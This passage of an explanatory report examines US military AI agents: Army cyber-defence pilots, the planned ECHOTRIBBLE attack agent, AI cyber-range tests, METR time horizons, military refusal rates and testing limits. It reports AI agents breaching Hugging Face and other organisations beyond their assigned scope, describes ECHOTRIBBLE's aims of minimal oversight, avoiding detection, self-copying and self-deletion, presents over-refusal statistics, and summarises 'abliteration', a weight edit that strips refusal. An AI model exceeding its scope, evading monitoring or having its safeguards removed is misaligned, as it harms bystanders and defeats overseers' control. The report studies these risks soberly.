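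Administrators would also get a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels of response within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses commands. Both are worth having, but the switch can't stop actions already taken, and undoing a command that cut a connection restores the connection but not whatever failed while it was down.

IRON is designed to have operational access, and people would approve the thresholds in advance instead of approving each action. Pugh described an "autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator", or one made together with the operator. He had gone further in August, when he said that agents might respond "perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions.

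The thresholds will decide a good deal of what happens. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of acting against a harmless computer and *L* the cost of leaving a real intruder alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, so the system should act when:

*p > C / (C + L)*

If leaving an intruder in place does 20 units of harm and wrongly isolating an office laptop does 1, IRON should isolate the laptop on any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being real. If wrongly isolating a server that carries radio traffic for troops does 200 units of harm, the threshold for that server rises to about 91%. A single threshold for the whole network would be wrong for nearly every machine, so administrators need to know what each machine is for before they choose.

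A 90% detection rate doesn't determine how often an alert is real, either. Suppose a network has a million events in a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector with that rate finds 90 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in twelve is real. By the calculation above, those odds are enough to justify isolating a laptop, but acting on every alert could interrupt up to 1,000 innocent users a day. IRON is supposed to filter such alarms first, so the pilot's most useful result would be the share of its actions that were mistakes.

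An attacker could also try to make IRON cause damage, for example by faking signs of intrusion on a healthy server so that the system isolates it. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, told companies in August that vulnerable agents would make matters worse, because an enemy who attacked them would leave the Army exposed. He called the recent break-in at the machine learning company Hugging Face by an OpenAI model a "reality check", and pointed out that it was unintended, whereas an enemy's attack would be deliberate.

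Sok also warned companies about cheap pilots that become expensive through token costs. Flooding the Army with false alerts could raise its token costs as well as distract its defenders. Pugh's deception agents would impose similar costs on attackers by luring them away from the Army's most valuable systems so that they spend "down their tokens" elsewhere.

The solicitation was open for only a week and drew 108 submissions, which the Army cut to ten companies and then to two. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, names the winners as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology integrator, and puts the combined value at $2.6 million. Pugh had expected to announce the awards on 16 October. World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams use, and says it is doing similar work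 for the Air Force. Amazon's part is less clear. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that the new project manager for cyber warfare will run the pilot. Eubank said ARCYBER's Task Force Secure would operate the capability.

Griffin's $2.6 million is enough to test a prototype but hardly enough to defend the whole Army network. Pugh said in August that AI for the Army's cyber defences needed dedicated funding because ARCYBER couldn't pay for it from its operating budget alone, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* (2026). Judging by what is public, the Army is still further along than the Air Force's cyber arm. In *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses*, Guzman describes a plan of hardened networks, constant monitoring and stricter identity checks that includes no agents of the Air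 Force's own.

### Old networks

These agents must work on networks that the Pentagon has neglected. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who heads both the Defense Cyber Defense Command and DISA, said in September that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, delaying patches and upgrades to operating systems (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). He said AI makes the delay more dangerous because an attacker can use it to chain together several weaknesses that each look minor. He also said the number of newly discovered flaws with no available fix had risen tenfold.

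Old equipment could make defensive agents more necessary but less useful. IRON would act through security tools on the network, so it could do little to protect a machine too old to run them. Automatic patches are also riskier on old systems, because software that depends on the flawed version may stop working. And a sandbox that copies a modern, well-organized network would prepare an agent poorly for a network that nobody has fully documented. The Army could try new agents first on its best-maintained systems, but the badly maintained ones probably need the help more.

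Stanton supports automation, and he said static defences would not work against AI. But he set a condition for operators, saying "if you don't know what the agent's doing, you're not unleashing an agent" on his network. He imagined an infantryman under fire whose radio depends on a circuit in the DODIN, and an agent that cuts the soldier off by changing a setting for a good security reason. Stanton called that an unacceptable risk and suggested using digital twins (working software copies of a network) to forecast the effects of a change.

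Stanton's condition is stricter than Eubank's probation, because he would apparently refuse even an agent with a clean record if nobody understood why it acted as it did. A language model's reasoning would be hard to understand that well. Its actions are easier to understand if it can send only a short list of commands, each tested on a copy of the network. IRON's seven functions are the right sort of list, provided that new functions are tested before they are added.

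### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain has a broader plan that is further from use. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in May 2026 that the agency had a blueprint for a national defence built on agentic AI. On 7 July its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the plan in more detail, under the name Cyber Shield. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026), red-team agents would look for weaknesses, blue-team agents would fix them, and the system would also detect and contain breaches inside and outside government. The NCSC listed six capabilities, including explainable AI, agents that work across organisations, and scanning on a national scale.

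Griffin covers one army's network, where a single institution owns the computers, sets the rules and answers for mistakes. Cyber Shield is a civilian plan that would extend to organisations GCHQ doesn't run. If a British agent isolated a hospital's server by mistake, the hospital would want to know who had authorised it, and agreeing on who can authorise such actions may take longer than building the agents. Griffin has contractors and a list of permitted actions, while Cyber Shield was still inviting partners in July.

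Two security specialists told SecurityWeek that the plan was aimed at the wrong problem, or at least came too early. Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse said that most victims today had failed at basics such as patching and access control. Michael Adjei of Illumio, also a security company, said old infrastructure and slow patching would keep cyber defence from working at machine speed. The NCSC itself said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks carry out every stage of a real intrusion. That was days before the Hugging Face break-in, so the threat looks less distant now. Jepson's point about the basics still holds, because a patched server is harder for a person or an agent to break into.

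## Offensive cyber agents

Project Griffin's agents would act on computers that the Army owns, so the Army could limit what they touch, record what they do and reverse it. An agent that attacks a foreign network lacks most of those protections. Its makers can still restrict the tools in its harness, but the Army doesn't administer the network, so it can't limit the agent to a read-only account there or rely on the network's logs.

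An agent in a foreign network also has operational access from the moment it arrives, so it can't be only an adviser. Even looking around requires a break-in, which can have legal and political consequences if the other side notices.

Offensive teams can still use agents that only advise, because much of their work happens at their own desks. An agent at headquarters could sort intelligence about an enemy's networks or draft options for an operation. It could also propose each step of a live operation for a human operator to carry out. But a live operation run this way needs a working connection to the enemy's network, and every message gives the enemy another chance to notice. Some military networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection, so an agent inside one could not ask for permission even if instructed to.

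### Who approves an operation

Orders for US military cyber operations come from the President and the Defense Secretary and pass through the combatant commands, as they do for other operations. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, oversees CYBERCOM's budget, equipment and readiness but does not direct its operations (Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*). Her office therefore does not approve individual attacks, though it sets policy on AI in cyber operations.

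The detailed approval rules are mostly secret. A classified 2018 presidential memorandum let the Defense Secretary approve some urgent operations without taking each one through the White House. Federal law requires the Secretary to notify Congress of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours after they happen. Rudd told senators that the administration's new cyber strategy "affords additional operational latitude". That probably means fewer operations need approval at the top, though it could also mean a wider choice of targets.

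Suppose a commander wants an enemy's air-defence headquarters offline for an hour while aircraft pass. With a human crew, people can decide at several points. With an agent that is out of contact, they have to make most of the same decisions before it leaves:

| Decision | Human crew | Agent out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Is the effect worth the risk? | Senior officials, before the operation | Senior officials, before the operation |
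| Which systems may the operation touch? | The commander, and again if the crew finds something unexpected | The commander, before launch |
| Cause the effect now? | The commander, on the day | A trigger that someone set before launch |
| Stop? | The commander, at any time | Nobody, unless the agent checks in |

If the flight is cancelled, or the enemy moves its ambulance dispatch onto the same servers after the commander approves the operation, a crew could hear about it and stop. The agent would still carry out the order, which was right when the commander gave it, much as the fuel agent ordered a delivery that had already arrived. A person would have authorised both operations, but the agent would be acting on an out-of-date approval.

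### What Cyber Command wants from AI

CYBERCOM's $138 million AI request for 2027 includes money for offence. The budget documents quoted by Breaking Defense cite China's heavy spending on AI and argue that operators must respond faster than people can alone. Most of what they request for offence is staff work:

| Aim in the request | What it probably involves | Staff work or action |
|---|---|---|
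| Target development | Working out which enemy systems matter and why | Staff work |
| Automated planning | Drafting and comparing options | Staff work |
| Mission dependency analysis | Tracing which missions rely on which systems | Staff work |
| Shorter targeting cycles | Less time between choosing a target and acting | Mostly staff work, unless software also starts the operation |
| Automation in "manual workflows" | Replacing steps that operators now do by hand | Either, depending on the step |
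| "Agentic AI frameworks" | Software for building agents, in a budget item shared by all missions | Either, depending on the tools |

The first three tasks could take up much of an offensive team's time, and an agent that did them badly would still only be advising. But faster preparation also affects approval. If a team that used to bring its commander one option a week now brings five, the commander has to approve each in a fifth of the time, find more approvers or let some options wait. The documents list "increase operational throughput" as a goal, which suggests that options are not meant to wait.

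It is hard to tell how much AI is already used to carry out offensive cyber operations as well as plan them. Rudd listed "exploitation" and "maneuver" among the activities that CYBERCOM is using AI to improve, and those words normally describe work inside someone else's network. The 780th Military Intelligence Brigade is the Army's only offensive cyber brigade, according to the U.S. Army. In 2026, a commander's note in the brigade's magazine, The BYTE, described AI as being "deployed now" across the government, with uses including "even offensive cyber". Neither Rudd's list nor the note identifies a system or mentions an agent acting on its own, so both could refer to a chat assistant that helps an operator write code.

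ARCYBER has already begun work on automating attacks on enemy networks, although Sutton's stated priority is to automate "lower risk areas" so that people can concentrate on the most specialised work. Taken literally, that priority would make such attacks among the last tasks to be automated.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes a project codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, which aims to develop an agent that can find its own way through a network and "neutralize" targets there. The article draws on documents, obtained by the news site The Intercept, that ARCYBER had circulated to possible contractors.

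US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) is developing a tool officially named the Agentic C2 Framework Tool (C2 stands for command and control), according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. Its partners are an Army innovation centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia. On 16 July 2026, a notice on the government's contracting website asked companies for papers on a tool that could identify and neutralise "threats or targets".

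That wording would also fit a defensive tool, since removing an intruder from the Army's own network neutralises a threat. But Biddle quotes a question-and-answer document for contractors that describes the project as "primarily focused" on offence and defines neutralising to include disabling something temporarily or completely, or deleting it.

According to the non-profit's project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". It should also work in cloud and air-gapped environments, avoid detection, copy itself to other devices, contact the Army as little as possible and delete itself when finished. These features suit a secret operation, but they also remove the safeguards that the Army wants for IRON. A kill switch needs a connection, and if the agent attacks the wrong computer, then deletes itself having reported almost nothing, investigators will have little evidence.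 ECHOTRIBBLE's designers are aiming for an agent that operators will often be unable to watch, which Lt. Gen. Stanton ruled out on his own network.

Operators would keep some control by setting triggers beforehand that determine what the agent attacks and where. With a narrow trigger, such as one particular server, the agent would choose only its route, while with a broad one, such as anything that supports enemy air defences, it would also choose the targets. "Minimal human oversight" could describe either case, but the agent would exercise far more judgement with the broad trigger.

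The Army is still choosing a builder for the project. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that companies submitted 65 papers, which the Army narrowed to five at a virtual event on 6–8 October 2026, with funding and prototype contracts to follow. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, a short French article relaying Gizmodo's coverage, reports that the organisers selected one candidate on 8 October, but the other accounts don't confirm this. Help Net Security found no sign of a working tool, and ARCYBER did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage.

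Four days after the event, Lt. Gen. Eubank told a conference that all agent work had a human in the loop. According to MeriTalk, he also said there that ARCYBER was applying agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network". TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* quotes him as saying that the command has "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". His statements can all be true because ECHOTRIBBLE is not yet a usable tool, but ARCYBER is asking companies for an agent that its current rules would not let it use as designed.

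### Civilian networks and the race with adversaries

The experts who spoke to The Intercept worried most about what the agent might damage on the way to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, asked whether it would "go through a U.S. water utility on its way" because an adversary had set up there. Rudd told senators that foreign hackers often work through American-owned systems without the owners' knowledge. An agent tracing such a hacker could end up in an American company's server, and disabling the hacker's software might shut down whatever else runs there.

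Small error rates matter more when an agent is copied to many computers. If an agent has a 1% chance of misjudging each computer it reaches, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among 50 computers is about 39%. However, copies of the same agent would probably make the same mistake in the same circumstances, so a real operation might go wrong less often but damage many computers when it did.

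Malware that spreads by itself has damaged civilian systems without any AI. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. An AI agent might avoid some of this damage, since NotPetya could not check whether a machine belonged to a shipping company. This is the best argument for putting a language model in such a weapon, but it depends on the model recognising civilian machines and leaving them alone.

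William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the research organisation RAND, doubts that current public models have that judgement. He compared them with a 19-year-old Marine, whom commanders trust with a loaded weapon partly because the Marine understands enough about the world to think "I probably shouldn't do that". Marcellino may underrate what models have learned, since their training data includes a great deal about hospitals and water plants. The bigger problem may be that an agent can seldom tell from an enemy server which civilians depend on it. A human hacker has the same problem but can stop and ask a colleague.

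David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, calls a mandate to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already attacked targets nobody assigned to them. He founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he would probably oppose the project however the Army designed it. But those attacks did happen, and the agents involved had no orders to harm anyone.

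Officials usually reply that adversaries will use the technology anyway. Brandon Pugh said that "we can't shy away" from AI because of fears about it, and that American operators need the same advantage as their opponents. He was speaking about AI in cyber operations generally, a week before the ECHOTRIBBLE story appeared. Sutton told Congress that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were all using AI, and cited a February 2026 Google report that attackers were using its Gemini models at every stage of their operations. She also argues that those who adopt AI first will keep an advantage over those who follow quickly, and that defence alone is no longer enough.

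Her evidence supports using AI in offence better than it supports minimal oversight. Attackers could use Gemini as a chat assistant at every stage, asking it for help each time. An adversary's fast agents are mainly a reason to have fast defences, because breaking into the adversary's network doesn't necessarily stop an attack already under way on one's own. The Pentagon could still want offensive agents for deterrence, or for targets that no human operator could reach through a live connection. Such targets do require autonomy, but they account for only some operations.

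### What a simulated attack can measure

The best public evidence of what such agents could do comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and gives a model an attacker's starting point and a goal. An earlier range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

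| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
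| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), and the December run counts come from *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur). With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate there were 78%, it would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 5% of the time, so its true rate is probably higher.

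Zero Energy was also a harder test. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route in for the models to find. The models' goal was to take control of the network's research section, and they had to work out how. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attacker could afford many attempts at that price, but 15 hours is a long time to go undetected on a monitored network.

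The Zero Energy range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. The earlier ranges were easier still. AISI notes that they had no defensive tools and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. On Zero Energy, AISI also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, disabled the models' safeguards, and gave the models more access at the start than it intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

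The simulated network is easier to attack than real networks in some ways and harder in others. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Those less secure networks may well include the Pentagon's neglected ones.

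The results are a poor guide to ECHOTRIBBLE. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, and models of its size run in data centres. An agent that must be lightweight, work on an air-gapped network and rarely contact the Army could not rely on a distant data centre, so it would probably need a much smaller and weaker model. The Army may not yet be able to have an agent that is as capable as Astra and works alone behind an air gap.

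## How agents fail over long tasks, and what military testing covers

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on the Zero Energy range lasted about 15 hours. Long tasks are hard for agents partly because the chance of a fatal mistake grows as the task gets longer.

If an officer asks a chat assistant 20 separate questions and it answers each correctly 95% of the time, the officer gets one wrong answer on average, and that error doesn't affect the other answers. When an agent does a 20-step job in which each step uses the result of the one before, one wrong step can spoil the whole job. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, that is 36%.

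A reviewer helps a great deal. If someone checks every step and corrects a share *c* of the errors, the chance becomes:

*P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ*

With *c* = 0.8, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a clean job rises to 82%.

| Steps that end up right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (no reviewer) | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% (the same agent, with the reviewer) | 95% | 82% | 37% |
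| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls on one request and still finish, so the formula must be too pessimistic for some work. The main reason is probably that these agents can recover from errors. When a coding agent sends a faulty command, the computer returns an error message and the agent tries again. The fuel agent in the earlier example got no error message, because the supply system accepted the unnecessary request.

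Errors also cluster in certain jobs. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its jobs and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 95%, but it finishes 56% of its 20-step jobs without an error, compared with 36% if errors were spread evenly. However, a second attempt, or a second copy of the same model acting as a checker, will tend to fail on the same jobs.

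Other kinds of dependence between steps make failure more likely. An early mistake stays in the prompt and can mislead every later step. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which agents failed long tasks through an accumulation of small mistakes and changes of strategy, with no single wrong answer causing the failure. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of its first ten steps right but only a 90% chance on each of the next ten, its chance of finishing without a mistake drops to 21%.

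The reviewer's 80% catch rate is the least certain of these numbers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its mistakes, and that the errors they miss are the convincing ones. A more accurate agent can therefore produce a worse result if its reviewer trusts it more and catches fewer errors. If *p* rises from 0.95 to 0.97 but the reviewer catches only half of the errors instead of 80%, the chance of finishing a 20-step job with no uncaught errors falls from 82% to 74%.

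### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for 16 hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, so the figure is a lower bound.

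Most military work needs a success rate above 50%, and METR also reports horizons at 80%, which are necessarily shorter. If a model made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of task, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of sixteen hours would then correspond to about five hours at 80% reliability and 14 minutes at 99%. These figures follow from the assumption and are not METR's measurements. Real values could well be lower, since a model may fail some tasks however short they are.

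In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Its older task set had given 165 days for models since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of about four months.

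The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 16 hours could then be as short as seven hours or as long as 37.

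Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

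METR updated its measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

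Results on real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

That is fast progress, but the 50% mark is only a few hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly than METR's chart would predict. He blames the benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The gap is real, but the task sets differ so much that it is hard to say how much of it comes from the benchmarks.

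Staff work looks more like OpenAI's messy tasks than like METR's tidy ones. No program can check whether a commander's plan is correct, and in MA-Bench models did worst when they had to infer something that no document contained. An enemy may also be feeding the agent false reports. The kind of task matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. An ARCYBER agent that watches logs does work closer to monitoring training runs, so its success rate may be higher than average.

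### Refused requests

An agent can also stop because its model refuses to continue. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions, not orders, and the highest refusal rate among 31 public models was 98.2%. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* overstated this result, reporting that agents built on well-known models reject commands from military commanders "some 98 percent of the time".

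US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", then had another AI model sort the flagged replies into refusals, evasions and a simple lack of knowledge. Some of the results were:

| Model | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
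| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT 5.2 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1% | 39.2% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (a military model) | 33.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 66.7% |

Even the best model refused a quarter of the questions, which is a problem for a soldier who needs to understand a terrorist tactic to defend against it. The refusal rate across all soldiers' questions must be much lower, because the veterans deliberately picked provocative ones.

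The researchers first tried a quick fix called abliteration. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, took the average difference as the direction of refusal, and edited the model's weights to remove it. On a 20-billion-parameter model that their company had already tuned for military use, this raised the share of questions answered from 3% to 69.5% and reduced performance on other military tasks by about 2%. Raising the share to 93% reduced performance on those tasks by about 14%. They conclude that the lasting solution is a military model built from scratch, without the training that teaches refusal.

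Everyone who wrote the paper works for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and the company's founder is a co-author. The company has since released an agent called WarClaw. The paper's results make the need for a special model less obvious, because EdgeRunner Medium refused requests more often than DeepSeek R1, a free Chinese model.

By contrast, in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark on military rules and doctrine, Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1% of questions and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7%. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers more often than it refused, with an average accuracy of 93.1%. But the few refusals tended to be on high-stakes questions, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

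Small failure rates add up over a long job. An agent with a 1.1% chance of refusing at each step would refuse at least once in about a fifth of its 20-step jobs. A refusal is easy to spot when a person asked the question, but in the middle of an agent's run, the model may skip the step and carry on.

### The complexity argument

The theoretical objection that Defense One applied to Agent Network comes from *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), a general paper on language models that Vishal Sikka wrote with Varin Sikka of Stanford University before the Pentagon unveiled the project. *Hallucination Stations* starts from the amount of computing a language model does, which it puts at roughly *N²·d* operations for an input of *N* tokens, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The count does not depend on how difficult the question is. A small Llama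 model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens, whether the input asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation.

Their theorem concerns prompts that contain a problem of size *n*, smaller than *N*, that takes on the order of *n³* operations or more to solve. They claim that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" in its response, meaning it will answer without having done the work. The proof relies on a result by the computer scientists Hartmanis and Stearns that some problems become solvable only when more computing time is allowed. The paper adds that a second agent can't reliably check the first, because checking can take as much work as solving. For example, to prove by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, a program must compare it with about 10¹⁷ others.

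The argument is strong for problems that grow that fast, but weaker for the *n³* problems in the theorem. One of the paper's examples is multiplying two tables of numbers. Writing out two 100-by-100 tables takes at least 20,000 tokens, so *N²* alone is 400 million, while the multiplication needs only a million steps. The model has more than enough operations available, so the theorem wouldn't explain a wrong answer.

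The count also covers the model's basic operation, which a model that writes out its reasoning repeats for every token. Sikka and Sikka reply that each step is still limited and that the allowance of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. They present this as an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis for later work.

As with matching targets to aircraft, an agent can leave the hard calculation to ordinary software. For 20 cities, a standard method that reuses partial routes needs about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds, instead of trying all 10¹⁷ routes. Sikka and Sikka partly accept this. They mention composite systems as a way to reduce the problem, and say that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities".

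Checking is also often easier than their example suggests. A short program can confirm that a fuel delivery plan supplies every unit and overloads no truck, although proving that the plan is the best possible one is hard. A commander usually needs a plan that works, and can accept one that is 3% longer than the ideal.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) discusses a broader proof that every language model, whatever its training, will produce false output on an infinite set of inputs. As the title suggests, errors can still be rare in practice. A military buyer needs to know the error rate on its own tasks, which neither theorem provides.

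### Agents outside their assigned scope

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and counted about 700 agents in the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April.

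These companies know their models better than any customer does, so ARCYBER's statement that none of its agents has strayed is only as reliable as its ability to detect one that does. Richard and colleagues see the July disclosures as a symptom of a wider problem, which is that testing of advanced AI is still largely improvised.

### What military tests cover

The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. Richard and colleagues studied how much confidence such testing could justify. They reviewed 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. The practices include tests of performance, robustness, security, safety and how well people work with the system, but they rely on questionable assumptions.

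| What standard tests assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Combines tools into new actions, and the order of its steps matters |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | Chooses its own sources while it runs |
| The connected systems stay fixed | May gain tools and sub-agents after certification |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Takes different paths after small early differences |
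| Results stay valid until someone changes the software | Changes its behaviour as its memory grows |
| The objective stays fixed | May reorder its priorities by itself |
| A part's tested behaviour is a reliable guide to how it behaves inside the whole system | Passes other agents text whose content nobody specified |
| A person can supervise the system | Can work too fast, or change too much, for a person to follow |

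Current tests therefore work best on a component that gives one output at a time through known connections. They miss much of what an agent does during a long task. For example, an agent might recommend moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also moving the main force's screening unit an hour before an attack. A tester who sorts both into the class "reassign a unit" might examine only the first, and never find out that the agent would leave the main force exposed.

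An agent's memory causes a less obvious problem. For example, an agent might keep a map of ships up to date across a change of watch. It passes its guesses from earlier in the day to the new watch officer, who can't tell them from sightings. The agent no longer behaves as it did when it was tested, but no rule requires a new test because nobody has installed a new version. The paper finds that monitoring is more mature for changes in data than for changes in an agent's behaviour.

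Groups of agents are even harder to test. One agent's supply plan and another's strike plan can each be sound but assume different timetables, a fault that exists only when the plans are combined. Testing the whole group can miss it too. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

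Measuring that variation takes many runs. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 independent runs, the margin of error on its 80% success rate is about ±18 percentage points. With 400 runs, it falls to about ±4. That many runs is practical for a ten-minute task but much less so for a 15-hour one.

An AI model can do some of the grading by reading another model's record of its steps. But Richard and colleagues cite a study in which altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They would use AI judges to sort through results, but not to certify a system.

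They think testing can still support narrower claims. A tester can define a limited mission and sample situations within it, as makers of self-driving cars do with road types and weather, although an enemy is less predictable than weather. Tests can examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. Software can check high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent takes them. Because an agent changes in service, test results should have an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing them.

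The paper covers only public documents, so secret programmes may already do more. It includes no experiments on an agent and infers most of the problems from how agents and tests work. That reasoning is convincing for memory, where the gap follows directly from the rules on retesting, but it can't show how often any of these failures would happen in a real headquarters.

They also leave human supervision for later research. They explain why it is difficult, but assessing it would take experiments with people and a stable measure of the agent's performance for comparison. This gap matters because officials' assurances about agents rely heavily on the human in the loop. A command could start to fill it with few resources by planting known errors among an agent's recommendations and counting how many the officers reject. It could then use its own measured catch rate in place of the 80%.

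## When tool access becomes operational access

An AI agent can change military systems, not just advise on them, when at least one of its tools can write, send or start something and its account allows it. Its autonomy then affects how much it can change before a person notices. Of five agents that the Pentagon has built, launched or commissioned, only ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned attack agent, would clearly make such changes without human approval, and there is no sign yet that it works. For most of the others, whether they would do so depends on permissions that the Pentagon hasn't published.

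### Five agents and four questions

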